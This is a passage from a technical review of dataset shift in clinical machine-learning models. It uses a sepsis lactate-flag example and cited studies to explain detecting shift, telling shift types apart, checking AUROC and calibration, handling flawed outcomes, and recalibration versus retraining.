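| Conditional shift (flag rate in septic patients unchanged) | 14% | 20.9% | 8.6% | 0 |
| Covariate shift | 18.2% | 32.9% | 6.7% | 440 |
| Latent shift (more type 1 admissions) | 26% | 44.5% | 11.4% | 440 |
| Label shift | 50.5% | 75.4% | 30.9% | 1,000 |

The hospital does not need to choose between covariate shift and latent shift at this threshold, but it would at 40%. The other two assumptions lead it to treat nobody or everybody.

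### Why more target patients do not settle the question

Three numbers describe a population with a yes/no flag and a yes/no outcome: the flag rate, the risk with the flag and the risk without it. Unlabelled target data give only the flag rate, so each risk could be anything from 0 to 100%. If 44% of target patients have the flag, the sepsis rate is 0.44 × the risk with the flag + 0.56 × the risk without it, which could also be anything from 0 to 100%. Unlabelled data from a million more target patients would make the 44% estimate more precise but would not narrow that range. The same is true with hundreds of features, because any feature distribution Q(X) can be combined with any distribution of outcomes given those features, Q(Y|X).

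Tasche concludes that data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift, even when an analyst knows the source distribution and the target features perfectly. The exception is when the target features are incompatible with label shift. Otherwise, they fit both assumptions equally well.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) study what this means for classifiers in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In one of their constructions, with numbers added here for illustration, source cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are positive except those between 0.7 and 0.9. All target cases lie between 0.9 and 1. The model can only choose a cut-off and label everything below it positive.

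Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which misclassifies only the top 10% of source cases but labels every target case negative. Importance weighting counts only the source cases above 0.9, so it moves the cut-off to 1 and labels every target case positive. This cuts the target error from 100% to zero if covariate shift holds, but raises it from zero to 100% if cases above 0.9 have become negative. The source data and the target features are identical in both situations, so they cannot be used to decide whether to apply the weights.

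Their theorems show that learning can fail even when covariate shift holds. Suppose source cases take only odd values of a covariate, target cases take only even values, and every source case is negative. No value occurs in both populations, so the assumption that P(Y|X) is unchanged holds whatever the target outcomes are. The target cases could all be positive or all be negative. A classifier's error rates under these two possibilities sum to 100%, so every learning method has at least an even chance of misclassifying half or more of the cases in one of them. Giving each target value a tiny probability in the source would satisfy the overlap condition but would not help in a sample of realistic size.

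This result matters little for the lactate flag, which has only two values, each shared by hundreds of source patients. But with dozens of continuous measurements, hardly any target patient has an exact match in the source. Assuming covariate shift is then useful only with another assumption, such as that similar patients have similar risks.

Ben-David and colleagues identify two conditions that are sufficient together. The first is that the feature distributions are close, as measured by the rules the model can learn. The second is that a single such rule has low error in both populations. Assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. Without outcomes, a hospital can check only the first.

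Unlabelled data are more useful under suitable assumptions. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed grows without limit as the number of possible feature values grows. But in some settings most of those cases can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are easier to collect.

One response to the uncertainty is to give doctors a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single prediction. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies lists that must include each diagnosis for a set share of the patients who have it, such as 90%. It proves that no method without target outcomes can guarantee this under every possible shift and also keep the lists as short as possible.

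In the lactate example, if P(X|Y) can change freely, the septic patients in the target might all have the flag, or none of them might. A rule that covers both cases must list "sepsis" for at least 90% of flagged patients and at least 90% of unflagged ones. The same applies to "no sepsis", so at least 80% of patients would get a list with both answers, which gives the doctor no information about whether they have sepsis.

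### What target features can rule out

If P(X|Y) has not changed, the target population is a mixture of the source's two outcome groups in some new proportion. The flag is present in 65.7% of septic source patients and 21.9% of the others, so any mixture of the two must have a flag rate between those values. If the target flag rate were 70%, for example, the confusion matrix formula would give an impossible sepsis rate of 110%, and the hospital could reject label shift before any target outcomes arrive.

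A flag rate of 44% is well inside the range, but a second feature may show that label shift doesn't hold, because a change in the sepsis rate alone would have to account for the changes in every feature. Suppose the real cause is the change in admission types, and the hospital recorded home region in both periods. In the source, 52.1% of septic patients and 32.2% of the others live outside the city. Under label shift, the flag rate implies that 50.5% of target patients are septic, so 42.3% of all target patients should live outside the city. The actual share is 55%. With 1,000 source patients and 500 target patients, this gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

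Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn this idea into a formal test for a continuous summary of the features, such as a model's score:

1. Find the mixture of the two source outcome groups whose scores come closest to the target scores.
2. Measure the remaining difference, for example as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.
3. Simulate many datasets in which label shift holds, with the same numbers of patients and the estimated outcome rate.
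4. Reject label shift if the observed difference is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

The test can pass even when the label shift assumption is false. In one simulation, source scores average 0 in negative cases and 2 in positive cases, and the negative cases' average then changes in the target. The test usually detects this change, but not when the new average is 2. All target cases then look like positive source cases, so the data fit a mixture with 100% positives, although the true rate is 60%. The test would likewise miss a fault that gave every non-septic patient the lactate level of a septic one.

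Tasche suggests another check. If label shift holds, estimating the outcome rate group by group, as for sparse joint shift, should give the same overall rate as estimating it without groups, whichever feature defines the groups. In practice, the check's usefulness depends on the grouping. In the lactate example, grouping by admission type gives 26% instead of the ungrouped 50.5%, which reveals the error. Grouping by region gives 47.0%, which 500 target patients are too few to distinguish from 50.5%. The regions' shares of patients contradict label shift here, but the check uses the flag rates within each region and does not test whether those shares fit.

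The target features alone cannot refute covariate shift. Whatever those features are, each patient could still have the risk that patients with the same features had in the source population, which would leave P(Y|X) unchanged. The features can only reveal a lack of overlap, where the source data provide no risk estimate for some target patients. They cannot refute pure conditional shift either, because 14% of patients could still be septic, with the same distribution of features now found in septic and other patients. A flag rate below 20% or above 60% would refute latent shift with the two known admission types.

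Unlabelled data can also show that the choice between two assumptions makes no difference. Sparse joint shift lets the outcome and a few features T change together. Tasche shows that if the other features are distributed as before among patients with the same T, covariate shift and sparse joint shift normally either both hold or both fail. The lactate hospital could check this condition if it recorded admission type. If the flag rates within the two types were 20% and 60%, as in the source, both methods would give a sepsis rate of 26%. If the flag rate among type 1 patients were 63.7%, as in the outbreak example, at least one of the assumptions would be false.

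### Detecting that something has changed

Detecting that some shift has occurred requires less than this. An output-based detector compares the model's predictions for recent patients with those for a reference set. A feature-based detector compares the inputs or, for images, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from each image. Either detector would give the lactate hospital a clear alarm, because the rise from 28% to 44% is about six standard errors with 1,000 source and 500 target patients, but the alarm would be the same for all four rows of the first table.

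Roschewitz and colleagues compared the two kinds of detector on images from three tasks: detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays (the public PadChest and RSNA collections), grading breast density on mammograms (EMBED) and detecting diabetic retinopathy on retinal photographs (three collections). They created shifts by resampling images to change the disease rate, the share of women, or the mix of scanners or sites. For each setting they drew 200 test sets and counted how often each detector raised an alarm.

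The conference version, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, came with public peer reviews and a reply that gives these detection rates for PadChest with 1,000 test images:

| Detector | Change in disease rate | Change in share of women | Change of scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 100% | 5% | 75% |
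| Image features | 65% | 100% | 100% |

False alarms on unshifted data occurred about 5% of the time in most settings, so the output-based detector was no better than chance at detecting a change in the share of women. That might not matter if the pneumonia model's predictions don't depend on sex. But the detector would also miss a loss of accuracy that left the overall distribution of predictions unchanged. Together, the two detectors detected the three shifts close to 100% of the time on average.

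Detection depended heavily on which network extracted the image features. The best networks had been trained on images without diagnoses or other labels. They detected, on average, 85% of the changes in the share of women with 250 test images, and all of them with 1,000. Two networks trained on labelled images missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% in the RSNA data, even with large test sets. Training a network to recognise pneumonia does little to make it retain other information about the patient.

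### Naming the type of shift

Roschewitz and colleagues then try to work out which kind of shift has occurred. Like Schrouff and colleagues, they count a change of scanner as covariate shift. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compare the model's outputs and the image features in the reference and target sets. Stop if neither differs significantly.
2. Estimate the disease rate in the target from the model's outputs, assuming label shift.
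3. Resample the reference set, whose diagnoses are known, to match that rate.
4. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ significantly, attribute the whole change to prevalence.
5. If they still differ, the images have changed. Compare the outputs again too. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift, meaning that prevalence and images have both changed. Otherwise, report a change in the images only.

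The table gives the share of test sets for which the procedure named the right type. Averages are over several sizes of shift.

| True shift | Test images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or site | 500 (250 examinations for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence and share of women, RSNA | 1,000 | 97% |
| Prevalence and share of women, PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
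| Prevalence and scanner or site, retinal photographs | 1,000 | 100% |
| Prevalence and scanner or site, mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |
| Prevalence and scanner or site, PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |

The reference sets needed at most 2,000 images. When only the share of women changed, the procedure was right more than 90% of the time with 500 images, except at one size of shift.

#### What the procedure has to assume

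These results are consistent with the impossibility arguments because the procedure adds its own assumptions. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains, in a different setting, that if P(X|Y) is fixed, any change in the features must come from a change in P(Y). Without that condition, the change could have other explanations.

At the lactate hospital, with the flag as the only feature, the procedure would report a prevalence shift whichever row of the first table was true. It would estimate a sepsis rate of 50.5% and resample the source patients to that rate. The flag rate in the resampled group would then match the target's 44%, because the estimate is defined as the sepsis rate that produces this match.

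Adding region as a feature helps only partly. If the mix of admissions had changed, 42.3% of the resampled patients would live outside the city, compared with 55% of the target patients. The procedure would correctly report a mixed shift, since P(Y) and P(X|Y) had both changed, but it would still estimate the sepsis rate at 50.5% instead of 26%. If the new assay were the cause, 35% of target patients would live outside the city. With enough patients, the procedure would again report a mixed shift, even though sepsis had not become more common.

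Images contain far more information than one flag, and a new scanner is less likely to alter a model's scores in exactly the way a change in prevalence would. This is probably why the procedure did much better in the experiments than it would here. Still, a verdict of "prevalence only" is reliable only if the image features capture every relevant change in the images and the test sets are large enough to reveal it. Step 4 treats a nonsignificant difference as no difference, so a small sample makes that verdict more likely.

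The procedure also cannot detect a change in the outcome definition, such as the change in the sepsis criteria, because the inputs stay the same. All the shifts in the experiments came from resampling labelled images, so the correct answer was always one of the three the procedure can give.

The papers state the central assumption inconsistently. One printed definition of prevalence shift has P(Y|X) staying the same. A reviewer of the conference version found a different statement, that P(X) stays the same, and Roschewitz and colleagues replied that they had meant P(X|Y). The method needs P(X|Y) to be fixed, because resampling patients by diagnosis leaves P(X|Y) unchanged and generally alters P(Y|X) and P(X).

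#### The reviewers' objections

The same reviewer at first recommended rejecting the paper, arguing that without diagnoses it is difficult to tell whether a change in the model's outputs comes from a change in disease rates or from the model performing poorly on unfamiliar data. The reviewer also asked whether the image features might omit some patient characteristics, since different networks detected the same shift to different degrees. Another reviewer said the value of knowing the type of shift was unclear because the paper did not test whether corrections based on it worked. This reviewer added that the type alone may not reveal which diagnoses or characteristics had changed.

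Roschewitz and colleagues replied that diagnoses can take weeks to arrive and that records of age, sex or scanner reveal only changes in what staff record. They agreed that outputs alone are not enough, which is why their method also uses image features. They added that the networks trained without labels differed from one another but all did better than those trained with labels. Both reviewers then recommended acceptance. The reply makes a good case for combining outputs and image features, but the first objection still applies whenever a change in the images affects both in the same way as a change in prevalence would.

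### Monitoring in hospitals

Subasri and colleagues, whose work on seven Toronto hospitals was discussed earlier, monitored a model that predicts death in hospital with an output-based detector that uses maximum mean discrepancy. Some alarms coincided with a loss of accuracy. For instance, when doctors ordered fewer BNP and D-dimer tests, predictions got worse for some groups, including patients with respiratory or neurological disorders.

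The researchers also used the alarms to decide when to retrain the model, which worked better during the COVID-19 pandemic than leaving it unchanged. Updating every 120 days on patients from the most recent 60 days gave the best results. Updating too often, or on too long a period, risked overfitting or losing what the model had learned earlier. Updating on all recent patients also worked better than updating only on those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly.

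A hospital can detect a shift without outcomes, but it needs them to retrain. Because the model predicts death within two weeks, those outcomes arrive soon; for a model that predicts death within a year, the wait would be much longer. An improvement over an unchanged model does not prove that the alarms came at the right times, since retraining on recent patients might have helped at other times too. An alarm based on the model's outputs also does not show whether P(Y), P(X|Y) or P(Y|X) has changed. The hospital can retrain on new outcomes without knowing this, but a correction made before they arrive depends on the answer.

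Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, looked for a link between changes in features and changes in model performance over a longer period. They used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in the Boston database MIMIC-IV, of which 2.9% ended in death. The 61 features included age, sex, ethnic group and broad categories of diagnoses and procedures. They reduced the features to three dimensions, estimated their distribution in each year and grouped years with similar distributions. Separately, they trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital, tested each model on every year, and grouped the years by the results.

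Both analyses divided the period into an earlier and a later part. The features changed between 2014 and 2015, and the random forests' sensitivity changed between 2013 and 2014. The main cause appears to be US hospitals' switch in 2015 from ICD-9, an international coding system for diagnoses, to its successor, ICD-10. Models generally did better on years that used the same coding system as their training data. Mortality was stable throughout, so the change was not in prevalence.

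Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two groupings agree more than expected by chance, gave P values of 0.02 or 0.03 for all six performance measures with random forests. With gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, one of the six measures was not significant under one way of grouping the years (P = 0.08).

This evidence is weaker than it appears from the P values. The test treats the 12 years as independent, but each grouping only splits them at one point in time. If one split comes after 2014 and the other after 2012, the P value is still about 0.03, so any two series that break near the middle of the period would appear related. The dates are also uncertain by up to a year, because the database groups admissions into three-year periods to protect privacy. Fernández-Narro and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate the break, but they reached the same main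 conclusions when they used the three-year periods directly.

A hospital could have run only part of this analysis before outcomes arrived. The researchers report both a change in P(X) and a concept shift, but they found the concept shift by comparing P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) across years, which requires knowing who died. Comparing features alone would have revealed the change of coding system, which the hospital already knew about, but not how much accuracy the models would lose. The study did not test whether a change in features one year could predict a loss of accuracy the next.

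## Checking the assumptions with outcomes from the target period

Suppose the lactate hospital chooses 200 target patients at random, waits for their outcomes, and finds 52 cases of sepsis. The sepsis rate is 26%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 32%. This excludes the rates implied by conditional shift (14%), covariate shift (18.2%) and label shift (50.5%), so latent shift is the only one of the four readings left. With 50 patients, the interval would have been about 14% to 38%, which excludes only label shift.

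The evidence against covariate shift is the weakest, because the 18.2% is itself an estimate from 1,000 source patients. The gap is about 2.3 standard errors after allowing for error in both figures.

These outcomes are consistent with latent shift but don't prove it. A rise in sepsis combined with an analyser that reads slightly high, as described earlier, would produce the same 26% and the same risks with and without the flag. The hospital can use outcomes to check whether P(Y), P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) has changed, but not to determine why.

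The rest of the example uses the same 200 patients. Sepsis developed in 39 of the 88 patients with the flag (44.3%) and in 13 of the 112 without it (11.6%).

### What each shift does to AUROC and calibration

An ROC curve plots a model's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold τ:

sensitivity = P(f(X) > τ | Y=1)

false positive rate = P(f(X) > τ | Y=0)

Sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold depend only on the model and on P(X|Y). Label shift keeps P(X|Y) fixed, so the ROC curve and the AUROC stay the same. Calibration changes because it compares f(x) with the risk P(Y=1|x), which label shift alters.

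For covariate shift, the average calibration error in the target is

Σ q(x) |f(x) − P(Y=1|x)|

If the model gives the correct risk for every x in the source, and the target contains no new values of x, every term is zero regardless of how the mix of patients changes. The ROC curve can still change because P(X|Y) has changed.

These two results are the core of the framework in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024). The framework defines a change in case-mix as a change in the distribution of whichever variable is the cause. In prognosis, the features usually precede the outcome. A model that predicts ten-year heart attack risk from age and diabetes should stay calibrated when it moves from a general practice to a diabetes clinic, but its AUROC may change. In diagnosis, the disease usually precedes the features. A model that detects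 strokes on brain scans should keep its AUROC when it moves from a general hospital to a stroke centre, but its predicted risks will probably be wrong.

The result for covariate shift requires a model to predict the right risk both for patients with the flag and for those without it, which is a stricter condition than calibration in the everyday sense. A model that predicts 14% for every patient is calibrated in the lactate hospital's source data, since 14% of those patients are septic. But 14% is not the right risk for either group, so the result doesn't cover this model, and the model loses calibration when covariate shift raises the sepsis rate to 18.2%. A model that leaves out useful features can lose calibration in the same way.

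There are other exceptions:

- Neither result applies cleanly to a diagnostic model that mixes causes of the disease with its effects, as a realistic sepsis model would.
- A change in a hidden confounder can disturb both AUROC and calibration.
- AUROC can stay the same under covariate shift by coincidence, when one change in the mix of risks raises it and another lowers it.
- Severity often changes along with prevalence, and sensitivity and specificity then change too.

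Label shift would leave the whole ROC curve in place, but the curve at the lactate hospital has moved. With a single flag, the curve has only one point between its two ends. The flag is present in 75.0% of septic patients (39 of 52) and 33.1% of the others (49 of 148), up from 65.7% and 21.9% in the source. The hospital could easily mistake this for label shift, because the predicted risks are too low and the AUROC in its 200 patients is 0.71, against 0.72 in the source. The AUROC barely changes because the gain in sensitivity and the loss of specificity almost cancel out.

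Van Amsterdam tested the framework on a published review of cardiovascular models, with 1,170 validation studies of 342 models. The test used the relative change in AUROC above 0.5 between the original study and the validation. The variance of this change was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1), as the framework predicts. However, the diagnostic group included only 16 validations of 11 models. The review also had no usable calibration figures, so the framework's prediction about calibration remains untested.

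The framework implies that if a model's AUROC and calibration are both the same at a new hospital, the two hospitals most likely have similar patients. If a diagnostic model's AUROC holds steady while its calibration shifts, the patients probably differ, so the stable AUROC is stronger evidence that the model's discrimination holds across populations.

### Why the AUROC changed

A lower AUROC can mean that the target patients are harder to tell apart or that the model's predicted risks are wrong for them. *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) separates these explanations by drawing a second curve from the predicted risks alone. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a case and 0.7 of a non-case. If the model is calibrated for the hospital's current patients, the observed ROC curve should match this second curve.

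They illustrate this with a single normally distributed predictor and a correct model, which has an AUROC of 0.740. If the predictor varies half as much in the new population, the AUROC falls to 0.641, and so does the area under the model-based curve. If instead the predictor varies as before but its effect on the log-odds is half as strong, the AUROC also falls to 0.641, but the area under the model-based curve stays at 0.740. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC could not distinguish these two changes.

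The two causes can also offset each other. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, a test based on the change in AUROC detected no difference between two populations when the new patients were more varied but the predictors had weaker effects.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated if its model-based and observed ROC curves coincide and its average predicted risk equals the outcome rate. Their test checks both conditions because matching curves alone do not establish calibration. In their simulations, when every patient's odds were wrong by the same factor, the curves stayed close together and only the comparison of averages detected the error. The lactate model has nearly this kind of error. In the hospital's target period, the model-based curve has an AUROC of 0.717 and the observed curve has one of 0.71, but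 the average predicted risk is 18.2% and the true rate is 26%.

### Testing each variable in a causal graph

Comparing ROC curves treats the features as one block. Schrouff and colleagues test the variables separately, using a causal graph that the analyst draws in advance. For each variable, they ask whether its distribution given its direct causes differs between source and target:

1. Split each dataset into two parts, one for estimating weights and one for testing.
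2. Train a classifier to tell source from target using only the variable's direct causes, and use it to weight patients so that those causes have the same distribution in both.
3. Compare the weighted average of the variable in source and target. For an image or a long record, compare a short summary, such as the output of a model trained on the source.
4. Repeat on resampled data to obtain a P value.

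A significant difference means the environment affects the variable directly, not just through its causes. In comparisons between random parts of the same dataset, the test gave false positives about 5% of the time, though the rate was less stable in small samples. It also identified deliberately created shifts.

In the dermatology study introduced earlier, the graph has arrows from age and sex to the skin condition and the image, and from the condition to the image. According to the tests, the earlier differences in age, diagnoses and images came from direct effects of the environment. For example, among older women with one type of benign growth, the typical case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia. Because the environment affected every part of the distribution, there was no single correction to recommend for the accuracy gap between age groups, which had risen from 1.05%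 to 12.86%.

In the second case, an intensive care model uses the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the stay will exceed three days. Schrouff and colleagues built it with data on 17,641 patients from the general units of a Boston hospital and applied it to 10,442 patients from the hospital's two cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women rose from 1% in the general units to 2.7% in the cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7% in both, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

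The tests showed differences in age and sex, in five of 30 existing illnesses after adjustment for age and sex, and in treatments. Schrouff and colleagues attribute this compound shift to the reason for admission, which influences nearly everything else in the record but was not an input to the model. This explanation is clinically plausible, but the tests could not check it because the data did not include the reason for admission. Length of stay showed no significant difference once age, sex, illnesses and treatments were balanced. Either those variables already contain most of the information about the reason for admission, or the test failed to detect a difference.

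An attempt to fix the age gap showed why the type of shift matters. The researchers adjusted the predictions so that error rates in the general units were equal across age groups. The accuracy gap in those units fell from 7% to 0.8%, but in the cardiac units it grew to 11.4%.

#### Limits on power

Schrouff and colleagues advise using the tests to find problems, not to certify that a distribution is stable. The lactate example shows why. If the graph has an arrow from sepsis to lactate, the hospital tests whether the flag rate changed within each outcome group. The rise among non-septic patients, from 21.9% to 33.1%, is about 2.7 standard errors. The rise among septic patients, from 65.7% to 75.0%, is only 1.3. Someone who took this second result as proof of stability in septic patients would look for a fault that affected only patients without sepsis.

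The source contains only 140 septic patients, so their flag rate has a standard error of 4 points. Even with unlimited target outcomes, the test would therefore have less than an 80% chance of detecting the true rise of about 10 points.

#### Dependence on the graph

The findings also depend on which variables the graph contains. If it contained only sepsis and the flag, the tests would eventually detect changes in both prevalence and the flag rates. If the hospital had also recorded admission type and drawn arrows from it to the other two, the tests would detect a change only in admission type. Both findings would correctly describe the same patients, but only the second suggests a simple remedy.

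### Dividing a fall in performance between P(X) and P(Y|X)

A statistically clear shift may have little effect on predictions, so a hospital may prefer to ask how much each change contributed to the loss of performance. The usual method inserts an intermediate population with the target's features and the source's risks:

target loss − source loss = [loss under Q(X) P(Y|X) − source loss] + [target loss − loss under Q(X) P(Y|X)]

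The first bracket is the effect of the new patient mix, and the second is the effect of the changed risks. The intermediate loss comes from weighting source patients to resemble target patients. The method therefore needs overlap between the source and target patients, and outcomes from both periods.

The lactate model's mean squared error is 0.107 in the source, 0.132 in the intermediate population and 0.173 in the target. Of the total rise of 0.066, the change in P(X) accounts for 0.025 and the change in P(Y|X) for 0.041. This split depends on what the hospital recorded. If X included admission type, P(Y|X) would be unchanged and the change in P(X) would account for the whole rise.

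Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, further divide the feature term into baseline variables, such as age, and the remaining features given those variables. They then estimate how much of the change in performance across groups of patients each remaining feature explains, averaging its contribution over the possible combinations of other features. The first step requires no causal graph, but the second requires an assumption about what a shift in only some of the features would look like.

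They applied this decomposition to a model that predicts readmission within 30 days from four demographic variables and 16 diagnosis codes. Its accuracy was 70% in a hospital's general population and 53% in patients with heart failure, with 3,750 observations from each. Most of the drop came from the difference in patient mix. A simple comparison of averages flagged nearly every variable, but the decomposition gave most of the weight to two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this credible because over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

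Feng and colleagues note that developers typically respond to a large patient-mix term by retraining on reweighted source data, and to a large P(Y|X) term by collecting target data to update the model. They add that a diagnosis can become more common because staff document it differently, in which case the hospital should change its documentation. There may also be nothing to fix. For example, the lactate model's error rises under pure covariate shift even though all its predicted risks are correct.

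### When target outcomes mislead

All these checks assume that the hospital knows the true outcomes of a fair sample of target patients. Some hospitals never collect them. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monitoring a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients will need palliative care. The team planned to collect outcomes, but this required a separate data pipeline and other work took priority, so they monitored the model's inputs and predicted probabilities instead. Outcomes that are collected can still be wrong in several ways.

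#### Delay

Suppose the lactate hospital counts cases too early, when 30% of the patients who will develop sepsis have not yet done so. The apparent sepsis rate is 18.2%, exactly the rate expected under covariate shift. The apparent risks are 31.2% for patients with the flag and 8.0% for those without it, close enough to the model's predictions of 32.9% and 6.7% that the model would seem well calibrated even though it badly underestimates risk.

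The simplest solution is to include only patients whose full follow-up period has passed. If that takes too long, survival models can use incomplete follow-up. As Chen and colleagues explain, a patient with no event so far contributes the probability that the event happens later. The method assumes that, among patients with the same features, the end of follow-up is unrelated to when the event would occur. Dropping the patients without events makes events seem to happen sooner than they do, because later events are left out.

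#### Outcomes recorded only for some patients

Doctors investigate the patients they are worried about. Suppose the lactate hospital learns the outcomes of all 88 flagged patients but of only a random half of the 112 unflagged ones. The apparent sepsis rate is then about 32%, because flagged patients are overrepresented. Counting each investigated unflagged patient twice corrects it to 26%.

If doctors instead chose the half that looked sickest, and it included all 13 septic patients, the same weights would give 32.5%. The correction works only if the features explain which patients doctors investigate, apart from chance.

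A similar problem can affect the source data. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's error at a new hospital when the old hospital recorded outcomes selectively and the new one has none yet. Each source patient with a known outcome receives the weight

[q(x)/p(x)] × [1/π(x)]

where π(x) is the probability that the source hospital recorded the outcome of a patient with features x. The first factor corrects for the patient mix and the second for selective recording. Their estimator combines these weights with a model of the expected error, which makes it less sensitive to mistakes in either.

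The combined estimator, which corrects for both selective recording and differences in patient mix, was tested on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 US intensive care admissions. The outcomes included a raised BNP and low blood oxygen, which are known only if a doctor ordered the test. For BNP at two hospitals and low oxygen at one, correcting for selective recording alone gave a much lower error estimate than correcting for both problems. Nobody knows the true error, because the missing tests were never done. In experiments with simulated outcomes, where the truth was known, the combined estimator had the least bias at the hospitals with a different patient mix.

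The method assumes covariate shift and that recording depends only on observed features. Ulichney and Coston state that the available data cannot directly test either assumption. When they simulated violations of each, every estimator became biased. Investigating a random sample of target patients, whether or not a doctor was worried about them, would let researchers test the first assumption and would make the second unnecessary in the target. For sepsis, this could mean reviewing randomly chosen charts.

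#### Outcomes recorded after treatment has begun

Sepsis has no exact moment of onset, and patients can have it before they meet the official criteria. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read eight real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition.

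A model can therefore appear to predict sepsis when it is detecting the staff's response. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in the Epic Sepsis Model. Signs of treatment came before the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of cases, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. Using only predictions made before those signs, the AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) reports that the model ranked 53% of septic patients as higher risk before staff ordered a blood culture.

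If staff become quicker to order cultures between the two periods, more evidence of their suspicion enters the record before the official onset. The AUROC may then rise even though the model gives no earlier warning than before. Measuring performance up to the first culture or antibiotic in both periods would reduce this problem but leave the model with less information.

#### Treatment prompted by the model

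A deployed model can change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the lactate hospital treats every patient with a predicted risk above 25%, and treatment prevents a quarter of sepsis cases among them. In the target period, these patients would have had a 44.5% risk without treatment, but the hospital observes sepsis in 33.4% of them. The model predicted 32.9%, so it appears calibrated only because treatment lowered the sepsis rate.

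Retraining on these outcomes can do harm. If the patient mix had not changed, treatment would reduce the flagged patients' risk from 32.9% to 24.7%. A model retrained on these patients would estimate their risk as just below the threshold. The hospital would then stop treating them, and the cases that treatment had prevented would occur again.

Treatments that have nothing to do with the model can cause the same confusion. A model for heart and metabolic disease, developed on data from 1989 to 2005, overestimated risk in an Australian study that ran from 2004 to 2012, perhaps partly because more people were taking statins and blood pressure drugs. Whether such a model is wrong depends on whether it should predict risk with current treatment or without it.

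Schrouff and colleagues recommend running a new model at first without letting it influence care. Outcomes from that period are free of the model's effects. Once the model influences care, the hospital needs at least a record of who received treatment because of it. Even that may not be enough, because if every flagged patient receives treatment, the data contain no similar untreated patients for comparison.

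### Recalibration or retraining

Once the hospital has trustworthy outcomes, it can update the model to fit them. Intercept recalibration adds one constant to every patient's log-odds. Full recalibration also multiplies the log-odds by a slope, which makes the predictions more or less extreme. Retraining re-estimates every coefficient.

| Update | What it assumes about the change | Quantities to estimate |
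|---|---|---|
| Intercept recalibration | Every patient's odds changed by the same factor | 1 |
| Full recalibration | The change in a patient's risk depends only on the old predicted risk | 2 |
| Retraining | Any relationship the model can represent, but future patients resemble the new data | One per coefficient, or many more |

Intercept recalibration changes the risks in the same way label shift does, but it does not require P(X|Y) to be unchanged. In the lactate hospital, as shown earlier, matching the average prediction to 26% brings both risks within a percentage point of their true values. Sampling error in the sepsis rate matters more than the small error in the assumption. If the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 32%, the recalibrated risk for flagged patients could be between 36% and 54%.

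The 200 outcomes are too few to show whether the slope also needs to change. The estimated slope is 0.94, with a 95% interval from about 0.57 to 1.31, so the old predictions could be much too extreme or not extreme enough. With a single flag, full recalibration and retraining give the same answer because both fit two risks. But with 30 features, retraining would have to estimate 30 coefficients from 52 septic patients. For comparison, Elayan and colleagues used a sample size formula to calculate that their seven-predictor cardiac arrest model needed 33,123 patients, or about 70 cases at the overall outcome rate.

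Retraining from scratch is unattractive when the target sample is small, even if it is perfectly representative. In simulations with a mild change in patient mix, *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* found that a model trained only on target patients had the worst Brier score and the widest interval, although the differences between methods were small. Retraining becomes more attractive when recent data are plentiful, as in Guo and colleagues' MIMIC-IV experiments, where newer training data helped more than alignment did.

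Sometimes a simple update cannot correct a model. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after other researchers had refitted the intercept. The developers had used younger patients, and the effects of body mass index and cholesterol on dementia vary with age. Refitting the slope would make the predictions less extreme, but it would apply the same correction to an old and a young patient with the same predicted risk, so retraining or adding an interaction with age would be a better repair.

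Swaminathan and colleagues object more generally to updating a model before finding out why it is miscalibrated. They imagine a cancer model from hospital A that is miscalibrated at hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. Recalibration makes the model fit hospital B's data. But if hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's grading, the original model will be better even at hospital B.

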